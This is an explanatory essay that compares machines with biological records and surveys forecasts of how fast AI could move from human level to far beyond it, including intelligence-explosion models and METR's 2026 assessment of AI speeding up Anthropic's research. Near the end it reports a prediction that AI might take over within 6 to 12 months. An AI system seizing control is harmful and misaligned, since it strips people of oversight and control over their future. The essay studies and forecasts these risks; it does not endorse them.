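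Picking only top speed and altitude is the opposite mistake. One safeguard is to choose the metric before looking at who wins, and to ask whether anybody has paid for a machine to do the task. Throwing goats off cliffs fails that test, but time aloft passes even though birds are still ahead, because companies are paying for drones that can stay up for months. The test is also biased, since people rarely pay for a machine to attempt something they think machines can't do, and biology is likely to keep its lead longest on those tasks.

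## Is the history of other machines evidence about AI?

The history of other machines is fairly good evidence that AI can pass human level, but poor evidence of how fast it will. People who draw on this history usually reason as follows:

1. Biological records come from the constraints on animals' bodies, not from the limits of physics.
2. Engineers who match a biological record go on improving their machines.
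3. Thinking is a task like the others, which a physical system performs and engineers can build a machine to do.
4. So AI has no reason to stop at human level.

### Do the premises hold?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for the first premise in *Superintelligence* (2014). Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a computer chip switches billions of times. Signals travel at up to about 120 metres per second along nerve fibres, but at close to the speed of light between computers. A brain has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a warehouse. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), adds that a brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make both movement and birth harder. Bostrom suggests that humans are probably the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, since we did it as soon as any species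 was able to.

Some biological records are close to a physical limit. A light-sensitive cell in the human eye can respond to a single photon, the smallest amount of light. No engine can be more than about five times as efficient as muscle. The brain seems to be far from such a limit. If each operation erases about ten bits, Carlsmith's physical maximum for the brain's 20 watts is about a million times his middle estimate of how much computing the brain does. But this only shows that there is room for more computing, which does not guarantee more intelligence.

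The second premise has held up well, though the combined table over-represents contests that machines could win. Machines have matched the biological record in 18 of the table's contests and become clearly superior in 15 of them. The other three are draughts and limit poker, where a program that plays almost perfectly has little room to improve, and humanoid sprinting, where robots passed the best human only in August 2026.

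The philosopher David Chalmers's argument for the third premise does not depend on aeroplanes or engines. In *The Singularity* (2010), he reasons that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. Whether they can go further depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get a more intelligent result. Having a child is not extendible, because parents create a human-level intelligence without learning how to create a greater one. Copying a brain neuron by neuron might not be either. Programming and machine learning, which engineers use to build today's AI, are usually extendible.

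### Passing human level and passing it quickly

Bostrom compares AI to a train that might not even slow down at "Humanville Station". The chess record is consistent with this, since programs improved at nearly the same pace before and after they matched the best human. But steady progress can still be slow, and chess programs took 49 years to reach that level.

The history of other machines gives little evidence of how quickly AI will surpass humans, because the time from matching the record to reaching ten times it varied so much, from 3 years for supercomputers to 98 for cars. Chalmers expects AI to exceed human level within decades of reaching it, but he bases this on how quickly people could extend the method that produced it, not on how long other machines took.

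At most, the history suggests as a rule of thumb that the pace of improvement before parity is a better guide to the pace just afterward than the biological record is. Applying this rule to AI requires a measure of AI's pace, and forecasters don't agree on one.

### Birds, planes and brains

Kokotajlo uses the history of flight to discuss when AI will reach human level. He writes that a sceptic in the late nineteenth century could have listed many things birds did that nobody understood, such as soaring for miles without flapping. The list would have been accurate, but the sceptic would still have been wrong about flying machines, because an aeroplane didn't need to do these things.

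He had an assistant collect data on the power and weight of early engines, and found that the best ones matched the power per kilogram of bird muscle at about the time the Wright brothers flew. He concludes that engine power per kilogram determined the decade in which people learned to fly, and that the Wrights' insight and experiments determined only who did it first. For AI, he suggests, the equivalent of engine power is the size of a neural network and the length of its training. The equivalent of matching bird muscle would be a network as large as a human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime.

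If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the middle estimate, it performs about 10²⁴ FLOP over the roughly one billion seconds of childhood and adolescence. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reports that GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The computing behind the largest training runs has since grown about 3.6-fold a year, so AI companies would have passed 10²⁴ FLOP around 2022. By Kokotajlo's analogy, human-level AI should follow within a few years of that.

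Kokotajlo calls this weak evidence and says he would like to know whether flight was typical. The other contests suggest it wasn't. Engines had matched muscle's power per kilogram by 1903, but no two-legged machine beat the best human sprinter until 2026, and no legged machine has outrun a cheetah. Running on legs required fast, precise control, and for most of that time few people worked on it. Similarly, biologists trying to simulate the worm with 302 neurons had enough computing power but lacked the knowledge.

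Kokotajlo's other argument is stronger. Evolution tends to produce complicated and efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would do, so the complexity of the brain does not show that AI has to be complicated. A sceptic would have to show that AI needs some particular feature of the brain and that engineers will not find a way to build it soon. The Wright Flyer, for example, flew in 1903 despite being far less energy-efficient than an albatross, so a bird's efficiency was not necessary for flight.

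### How far do artifacts lag behind evolution?

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI, wrote a short document comparing artifacts with their evolved counterparts. He mostly compared how much energy or mass each needs to reach a given level of performance. A machine can therefore be faster or more powerful than its evolved counterpart and still do worse by his measure. For example, an airliner that flies faster than a bird would do worse if it burned far more energy per kilogram carried.

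| Artifact and evolved counterpart | Measure | Artifact's performance |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine, kidney | energy used | about 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart, heart | energy used | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Solar panel, leaf | share of sunlight turned into energy | about 10 times better |
| Solar panel, leaf | time to collect the energy it cost to make | about 10,000 times worse |
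| Nvidia V100 chip, brain | operations per joule | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Nvidia V100 chip, brain | energy to manufacture | about 10,000 times worse |
| Light sensor, eye | overall performance for the power used | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
| Locomotion | energy used | about 100 times worse |

Christiano used the price of a solar panel to estimate how long it takes to generate the energy needed to make it. Panels cost about $1 per watt, which he converted into energy at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a panel needs 20,000 hours of full sun, or 4,000 days with five such hours a day. The fastest-growing water plants double in about half a day, so they collect the energy it took to grow them about 8,000 times as fast. Christiano acknowledges that this method can make evolution look up to ten times better than it is, because energy is usually a small part of what a product costs.

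Christiano thought the gaps between artifacts and their evolved counterparts were surprisingly small and consistent. He estimated that the typical artifact was 100 to 1,000 times behind, with a further gap of 100 to 10,000 times in the cost of making it.

Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, used this pattern to forecast when AI would transform the economy. She explained her reasoning in a podcast interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021). She started from the middle estimate of the brain's speed, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She divided this by ten because a model could transform the economy without doing everything a person can, then multiplied by about 100 because artifacts tend to be worse than evolved designs. This gave an estimate of 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run the model, ten times the estimate for the brain. She expected artifacts to keep improving, since the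 eye evolved over billions of years and engineers have worked on cameras for only about a century.

Training a model takes much more computation than running it. Cotra estimated training computation from running computation, using trends in how much computation models of different sizes had needed. This gave her three estimates for training, from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP, which she combined with others based on human childhood, evolution and the genome. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2052. Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post announcing the forecast, described its estimates as "very much in flux".

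### Is the gap really constant?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, called one part of this argument "crazy" in an online comment. That part was the assumption that, at any given time, engineers trail evolution by about the same factor in every field. He thought the evidence, Christiano's eight-page document, was small and fragile, and he proposed ways to strengthen it:

- Define which metrics the claim covers, precisely enough for someone else to repeat the comparison.
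- Explain why the size of a brain should correspond to the size of a neural network, and not, say, the computing a brain uses to learn to the computing a network uses in training.
- Make the estimates more precise and add more artifacts.
- Repeat the comparison for an earlier date, such as 1950 or 2000, and see whether the gap was still similar across fields.
- Develop a theory of why the gap should be constant, then check whether it applies to AI.

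Shah suggested a theory in which evolution and engineering are both searches through possible designs. If both are still far from the best design, the gap between them may depend mainly on how thoroughly each has searched, whatever the field. He also said he would probably have made the same choice as Open Philanthropy, because the extra work would have been hard and few people could have done it.

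The document's figures look unreliable. The figure for locomotion comes with a list of things to look up but no calculation. By AI Impacts' estimates, the albatross beat the Boeing 747 by a factor of less than four, not 100. AI Impacts could have supplied Shah's extra artifacts if it had finished its own comparison.

The intervals in earlier sections allow a rough version of the test over time. Aircraft became about 15 times as efficient between the Wright Flyer and the 747-400, or tenfold every 75 years or so. Engines that burn fuel took about 120 years per tenfold gain between Newcomen and Diesel. Nvidia's chips improved sixfold in the seven years to 2024, or tenfold every nine years. If chips and aircraft had both been 100 times behind nature in 2018, then at these rates chips would catch up by 2036, when aircraft would still be more than 50 times behind. Fields that progress at such different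 speeds can't stay similarly far behind nature for long.

This assumption barely affects Cotra's date. Astral Codex Ten reports that she expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but that it has grown about 10.7-fold. A tenfold error in the computing needed would move the date by about 1.8 years at the first rate and 1 year at the second. Her bigger mistake was to assume that better algorithms would make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, when the actual gain was about 200 per cent. She had based the 30 per cent figure mainly on one study of image recognition and said it was the part she had researched least. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into a later version of the model, the forecast date was 2030.

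Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He pointed out that the brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts, because everyone knows brains and chips use energy differently. He thinks they also use computation differently, and that people compare the two only because they don't understand either well enough to see this. One reply, which Astral Codex Ten attributes to the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, is that the brain's computing power is an upper bound on what AI needs. If researchers quickly find the best algorithm for the computing power they have, AI will match the brain by the time it has as much computing power, or earlier if the brain's algorithm is poor. This assumes researchers are very good at finding algorithms, which is roughly what Yudkowsky doubts anyone can predict.

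### What would a measure of intelligence measure?

Intelligence has no unit, so comparing AI with humans is harder than comparing the speeds of aeroplanes and swifts. IQ tests rank people against each other, so someone who scores 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as someone who scores 100. "Ten times human intelligence" therefore has no agreed meaning, and neither does a date when AI will reach it. Chalmers instead describes a system as far above the best human as the best human is above a mouse, but that still requires some way to compare the two distances.

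Computing power can be measured, but it doesn't measure ability. African elephants, for example, have about three times as many neurons as people. Cotra compared AI programs with animals of similar computing power and judged DeepMind's StarCraft program to be about as impressive as a honeybee. Astral Codex Ten questioned what the two were supposed to be impressive at.

Cotra avoids the problem by defining transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Filan asked her whether this was too vague, since it leaves out what the AI can do. Whether an AI meets the definition also depends on how quickly businesses adopt the technology.

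Another approach is to measure the length of the tasks AI can finish by how long they take a person. In 2026 Astral Codex Ten reported that AI could do most tasks that take people seconds and a growing share of those that take hours. This measure has a unit and no maximum, so it can show progress after AI matches people. But it has no obvious human record to pass, because people can work on a project for decades. Long tasks may also be easier than short ones, such as finding the key step in a proof.

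AI performance has no single measure, so AI will probably surpass people at different tasks in different years, much as aeroplanes have surpassed the swift in speed but not in how long they can stay in the air.

### Does learning from people hold AI near human level?

Language models learn mainly from text that people wrote, whereas aeroplanes were not developed from recordings of birds. A program that only imitates people has no obvious way to surpass them, so AI that learns this way might approach human level quickly and then slow down. Progress in chess did not slow at human level, and no other contest clearly shows such a slowdown.

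A program that only imitates people can still do better than each of them. Suppose three doctors each read a scan correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time, so a program that learned to give the majority's answer would beat each doctor. It would still make any mistake that all three make.

Yudkowsky points out that predicting text can be harder than writing it. A person can pick two large prime numbers, multiply them, and write down the product followed by the two primes. To predict the primes, a program has to factor the product, which is much harder than multiplying. Training therefore rewards abilities beyond the writer's, though it may not produce them.

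Programs can also learn from results instead of from people. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, and training strengthens whatever scores well. In self-play, the program is scored on games against copies of itself. The October 2017 version of AlphaGo, which easily beat its predecessor, learned entirely by self-play. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on games between human experts. That network was better at predicting the experts' moves, but the self-taught one was beating it within a day of training.

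Similar methods now work for language models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported taking a model trained on ordinary text and training it further on problems whose answers a computer could check, without showing it any worked solutions. The model's score on a hard American mathematics exam for school students rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose programs and an automatic test to keep the best. In May 2025 it found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. The best general method people had found for this case, dating from 1969, needed 49, so AlphaEvolve could not have copied its answer from them.

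If imitation were holding AI back, progress should have slowed as models approached human scores. By early 2026 it showed little sign of slowing. The best score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for example, rose quickly past the average person's. Astral Codex Ten found that the main trends had mostly continued, and that the length of tasks AI could do had started growing faster around 2024, when companies began letting models use more computing on each question. These are weak tests of whether progress stops at the level of the best experts, because the average person scores far below them on ARC-AGI-2.

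Learning from results needs a quick, reliable score. A computer can check a proof or a Go game in moments, but it may take years to find out whether a company's strategy was good. Kokotajlo sketches a similar argument that AI learns from experience more slowly than people do and would get too little of it in jobs like running a company or leading an army. He suspects that someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible case against aeroplanes. Still, if human data does limit AI, the limit will probably last longest in jobs like these. AI could then be far beyond people in mathematics while still close to them in management.

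### How much room is left above the brain?

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) tries to estimate how far AI could improve. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, labels it a "rough research note" and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. It measures the distance in effective compute, and estimates that better software alone could add about 12 orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion:

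1. A person uses about 10²⁴ FLOP to learn over a lifetime.
2. Forethought, writing before GPT-6 existed, assumed that it would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train. If each operation were as useful as one in the brain, GPT-6 would need 100,000 times as much computing as a person to learn. Software could therefore improve by at least five orders of magnitude.
3. The brain is not the limit either. People spend little of their lives in focused study, they could learn from better material, and evolution had to fit the brain into a body. Forethought puts the extra room at 4 to 10 orders of magnitude.
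4. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

The first five orders of magnitude depend on two uncertain numbers. With Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing power, a lifetime of learning takes between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP, so the gap to 10²⁹ is 3 to 7 orders of magnitude. The other 4 to 10 come from judgement about how good a learner could be, which nobody has measured. Together they give a total of 7 to 17.

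Hardware could add more. Forethought cites an estimate that chips of the present kind could become about 200 times as efficient. The physical minimum energy for erasing information would allow about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule if each operation erased ten bits, roughly six orders of magnitude more than the 10¹³ or so that today's chips reach. AI companies could also build more chips. AI used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, which could perhaps rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as people use now. Together, these increases could give AI about five orders of magnitude more energy.

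Even the low end of these estimates leaves far more room than engines had above muscle. That supports the claim that AI can pass human level, but a trillion times the effective compute does not mean a trillion times the ability. Chess programs gain less and less from more compute as they approach perfect play. No amount of compute would make it possible to predict the weather on a particular day next year, because tiny errors in today's measurements grow too quickly.

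Effective compute is hard to define across such large gaps. In a comment that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Christiano compared old and modern chess software. He found that modern software could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, which makes two decades of better software worth a factor of about 50. But he also found that no practical amount of compute would let the old software play at the level of 2015. Measured that way, the same improvement was worth far more than a factor of 50, and it is not clear that any finite number describes it.

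## How long might AI take to go from human level to far beyond it?

Forecasts range from a few months to a few decades, mostly because forecasters disagree about how much AI will speed up its own development.

None of the machines in the earlier contests designed its own successor. Computers came closest, since engineers have used them for decades to lay out new chips, but people still decided what to build. But AI research is mental work, so an AI as good as human researchers could do it. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" once a machine could design better machines, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026).

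### How the feedback would work

Suppose a company owns a fixed number of chips and has an AI that can do everything its human researchers do.

1. The company runs many copies of the AI, all looking for better ways to train and run AI models.
2. They find an algorithm that does the same job with half the computing.
3. The same chips can now run twice as many copies.
4. The larger workforce looks for the next improvement, which is usually harder to find.

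In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, puts the number of top human researchers behind the biggest advances in AI in the "double digits". If an AI became as good as they are, a company could run thousands or millions of copies of it.

Feedback alone does not make progress accelerate. Savings earn interest on interest, yet they grow by the same percentage every year. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, compared the feedback with the rising difficulty of research. The comparison comes down to a number, r, which is how many times software doubles in efficiency each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. After one doubling of efficiency, the next takes 2^(1/r) times as much research, and twice as many copies are there to do it. So:

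time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If r is 2, each doubling takes 71 per cent as long as the one before, so progress accelerates until software nears its limits. If r is 0.8, each takes 19 per cent longer than the one before, so progress slows. Eth and Davidson concluded from past research on AI algorithms that r could be high enough for progress to accelerate.

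This loop needs no new chips. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe two other loops, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which it helps produce more of them. Both are slower because they require building or refitting factories.

### The basic calculation

The simplest estimate treats the speed-up as constant:

time = distance ÷ (present rate × speed-up)

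We measure the distance between human level and far beyond it in orders of magnitude of effective compute. For the present rate, we can use Astral Codex Ten's reported growth in effective compute of about 10.7-fold a year, or 1.03 orders of magnitude, which combines 3.6-fold growth in computing with a threefold gain from better algorithms.

Nobody has measured the distance from human level to far beyond it. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) cites a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt about what a million-fold gain might bring. A company could have 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. Davidson and Houlden describe each as about three times as far above the top human expert as the top expert is above a median one.

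Chess programs do not yet meet that standard. A typical grandmaster is rated about 2,500, and Magnus Carlsen at his peak was about 380 points higher. Twenty years after programs passed the best human, the best program is about 730 points ahead of Carlsen, or 1.9 times the gap between him and a typical grandmaster. Chess has a ceiling that AI research may not have. A million-fold gain in effective compute would clearly put AI far past human level.

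The speed-up range comes from interviews, cited by Transformer, in which AI researchers estimated that automating their work would make progress 2 to 20 times as fast. The table also includes a shorter distance, a thousand-fold gain, in case that is enough. The longer distance is a trillion-fold gain, which Forethought thinks software could still make before it reaches physical limits.

| Gain in effective compute | No speed-up | Twice as fast | 20 times as fast |
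|---|---|---|---|
| Thousand-fold (3 orders of magnitude) | 2.9 years | 1.5 years | less than 2 months |
| Million-fold (6) | 5.8 years | 2.9 years | 3.5 months |
| Trillion-fold (12) | 11.7 years | 5.8 years | 7 months |

The longest distance takes four times as long to cover as the shortest, while the speed-up can divide the time by twenty. The estimate therefore depends more on the speed-up than on the distance. The table also slightly understates the times in the fast scenarios, because AI researchers would speed up software progress long before they sped up the supply of chips. If only software progress speeds up, a million-fold gain takes 4 years at twice the speed and 7 months at 20 times the speed.

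However, the speed-up would not stay constant, and how it changes depends on r. The next table shows how long software alone would take to improve a million-fold (20 doublings) with the number of chips fixed. At the recent pace, one doubling takes 7.6 months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Million-fold gain, starting at twice the pace | Million-fold gain, starting at 20 times the pace |
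|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 52 years | 5 years |
| 1 | equally long | 6 years | 8 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2.6 years | 3 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 13 months | 6 weeks |

The answer changes by a factor of 20 between an r of 0.8 and an r of 1.2. Researchers can't yet measure r well enough to say whether it is above or below 1, and Davidson and Houlden let it vary from about 0.4 to 3.6.

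### What forecasters expect

Davidson's first model, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), also divided distance by speed. Its interval ran from when AI could do 20 per cent of the mental tasks in the economy to when AI could do all of them. His best guess for the distance was about four orders of magnitude. Most of that interval comes before human level, and he thought the step from human level to superintelligence would probably take less than a year.

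In later work with Houlden, he estimates how many years of progress at the recent pace, from computing and software together, would fit into one year once AI can fully automate AI research. In their summary for Forethought, they give about a 60 per cent chance that software improvements alone would fit more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers. Its least certain input is how far software can improve before reaching its limits. In an online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of them called the estimates of that distance "especially speculative" and accepted that a much wider range, with a larger chance of a dramatic explosion, would be fair.

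The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, released a model in December 2025 that forecasts a series of AI milestones. The August 2026 update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), defines an early milestone, the automated coder, as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original model estimated the effective compute needed to reach this milestone from the length of the tasks that AI could finish, but nobody knows what length would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up human engineers.

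The time between two later milestones is closer to the interval from human level to far beyond it. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, so good that a company would sooner dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI and employ the best humans in the world. The second is a "top-expert-dominating" AI, which is better than top experts at virtually all tasks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think the first will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance of the second arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent, which implies a gap of about a year or less.

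The longest interval, from AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, starts when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Forecast | Start | End | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do 20% of mental tasks | AI can do all of them | about 3 years (median) |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do all mental tasks | superintelligence | probably less than 1 year |
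| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | machines do every task better and more cheaply | machines vastly better in all professions | 10% chance within 2 years, 60% within 30 (medians) |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | AI fully automates AI research | more than 3 years' progress made | 60% chance within 1 year |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | better than top experts at virtually all tasks | about a year or less (implied) |

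These forecasts disagree less than they seem to, because they cover different things. "All professions" includes plumbing and surgery, so the survey's interval may include the time needed to build robots. The other forecasts leave that time out. The survey also predates nearly all the evidence about AI doing research.

The models extrapolate AI's own trends, and none uses the historical intervals for aeroplanes, engines or chess. Yudkowsky did consider historical evidence in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), whose central question is the returns on reinvesting intelligence. He looked at the evolution of our ancestors, the growth of computing power and the record of chess programs, but did not use them to estimate a number of years.

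### Gradual or sudden?

In 2018 Paul Christiano published *Takeoff speeds*, the best-known case for a gradual takeoff. He defined a gradual takeoff as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. His main argument was that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already worth a great deal of money. Companies would deploy each version, so the economy would be growing very fast before the most powerful AI existed.

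In a 2021 debate with Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that weaker versions of AI need not change the economy much. Laws and established firms can keep a useful AI out of medicine or construction for years, while nothing comparable stops an AI company from using it on its own research. He also pointed to human evolution as a gradual process with abrupt results, since brains improved step by step but only one species went on to build cities and rockets.

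Machines have improved both gradually and suddenly. Chess ratings rose steadily, while the transatlantic speed record jumped in 1919, when aeroplanes could first fly far enough to cross the ocean. AI research may have a similar threshold when AI can do a whole project, because an AI that does 90 per cent of one still needs a human team to finish it.

According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano predicted in November 2026 that AI would progress very rapidly very soon and might take over within 6 to 12 months, and he called for a pause. If he is right, the four-year doubling of the world economy that he expected in 2018 will not come first. That doubling would take growth of about 19 per cent a year, and the economy now grows at around 3 per cent.

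### AI doing AI research in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work. But Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, produced the strongest evidence so far of such an acceleration two months later. Its staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They relied mostly on an index that combines models' scores on many tests and includes unreleased models. ifeng's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reported that the index rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year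 since then. The recent pace is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it by October 2026. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1 plus 80 per cent of the extra 0.9). The estimate surprised them because, less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November.

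The figure of 1.9 is less certain than it looks. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4, as Bot Mutiny reported. The index also has no natural unit, so a doubling in index points could look different on another scale, as the change in aeroplane speeds around 1911 did. Most of the tests have clear goals and answers that a computer can check, and AI learns tasks of this kind fastest.

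Outsiders also can't check the explanation. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap. In the same statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

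One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is AI doubling the pace of progress. The company says that it "may imminently" cross this threshold, but Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reads the results as showing that it already has. Cotra, who made the 2020 forecast from the brain's computing power, now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July, but agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

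Cotra also warns that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would require the acceleration to compound quickly. At a constant 1.9 times the old pace, a million-fold gain in effective compute would take about three years. If the pace started there and doubled every year, the gain would take about 20 months. For it to take only a year, the pace would have to double about every four months.

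#### Why twelve times the productivity is not twelve times the progress

Anthropic employees using its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with an older model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Progress sped up far less. Self-reports may be too high, but a rule known as Amdahl's law would produce such a gap even if they were accurate:

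overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster it makes that share. With s at 12, an overall speed-up of 1.7 means that p is about 45 per cent. If the other 55 per cent never went faster, the overall speed-up could not exceed 1.8, however good the AI became. AI already does more than write code, and further gains depend on how much of the rest it can speed up, such as choosing which experiments to run or waiting for their results. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reported that people reviewing the code had become the bottleneck.

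#### Reasons for doubt

A test earlier in the year measured how much AI could add on its own to a program that people had already worked hard to optimise. The program came from the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. The volunteers made the training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models the optimised program and up to $10,000 of computing each, and the models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The human contributors had needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent improvement, most of it on ideas that failed.

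*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent with a robot that helps people pick apples. A robot that reaches only the lower branches can clear them very quickly, but the harvest then slows again unless somebody builds a taller robot. If AI agents sped through the easy discoveries in the same way, the burst of progress would at first look just like the start of an intelligence explosion.

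*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists, models when feedback becomes strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill say the most uncertain link is how much a more capable AI raises the rate of algorithmic progress, and they call their numbers "very loose". They list shortages of data, computing and experiments as reasons an acceleration might stop, but they find none of these overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

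The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, written in September 2026, before METR's report, he says the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. By his reckoning, an improvement of 10 per cent leads to a further 1 or 2 per cent, then to a fraction of that, for a total of less than 13 per cent. His later post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, relies on records of how people inside OpenAI and Google use AI. He says the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could finish at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend predicted.

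Naam and METR may both be right, since they looked at different companies and different work. METR's index is made of well-specified tasks, while a real project includes vague goals and results that take weeks to judge. The disagreement matters for the forecast because AI would have to handle those parts of a project too before a company could do without human researchers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

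According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has needed more research spending than the last. They concluded that ideas are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answers that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to proving major results within about three years, largely through persistence.

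Forecasters who accept METR's figures still differ. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than half. Lifland and colleagues got the second half of 2027 by extending the recent pace in a straight line, the middle of 2028 by extending employees' reports of their own productivity, and February 2027 from their full model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up today. These dates are for the start of the interval, and they span more than a year, which is as long as the group expects the whole interval to last.

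### What could slow it down

The supply of chips is the most obvious thing that could slow progress. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. If the computing used for training stopped growing and AI gave no help, better software alone would take almost 13 years to produce a million-fold gain, instead of the 5.8 years in the table. Anthropic has described a scenario in which shortages of energy and chips stall progress, though it considers this unlikely.

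AI researchers also use up the chips they need for experiments. The median OpenAI researcher used about $50 worth of AI a day in April 2026 and roughly $600 by late August, according to a chart reproduced by Willison (2026). Eth and Davidson examined this problem, as well as the problem that training a new model from scratch takes months. If each training run takes three months, a company can train at most four generations a year, one after another, however clever its researchers are. Eth and Davidson think there are workarounds. For instance, a company could use a fourfold gain in efficiency to train the next model with twice the effective compute in half the time.

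METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic that would prevent further progress, but much of that analysis is among the redacted material.

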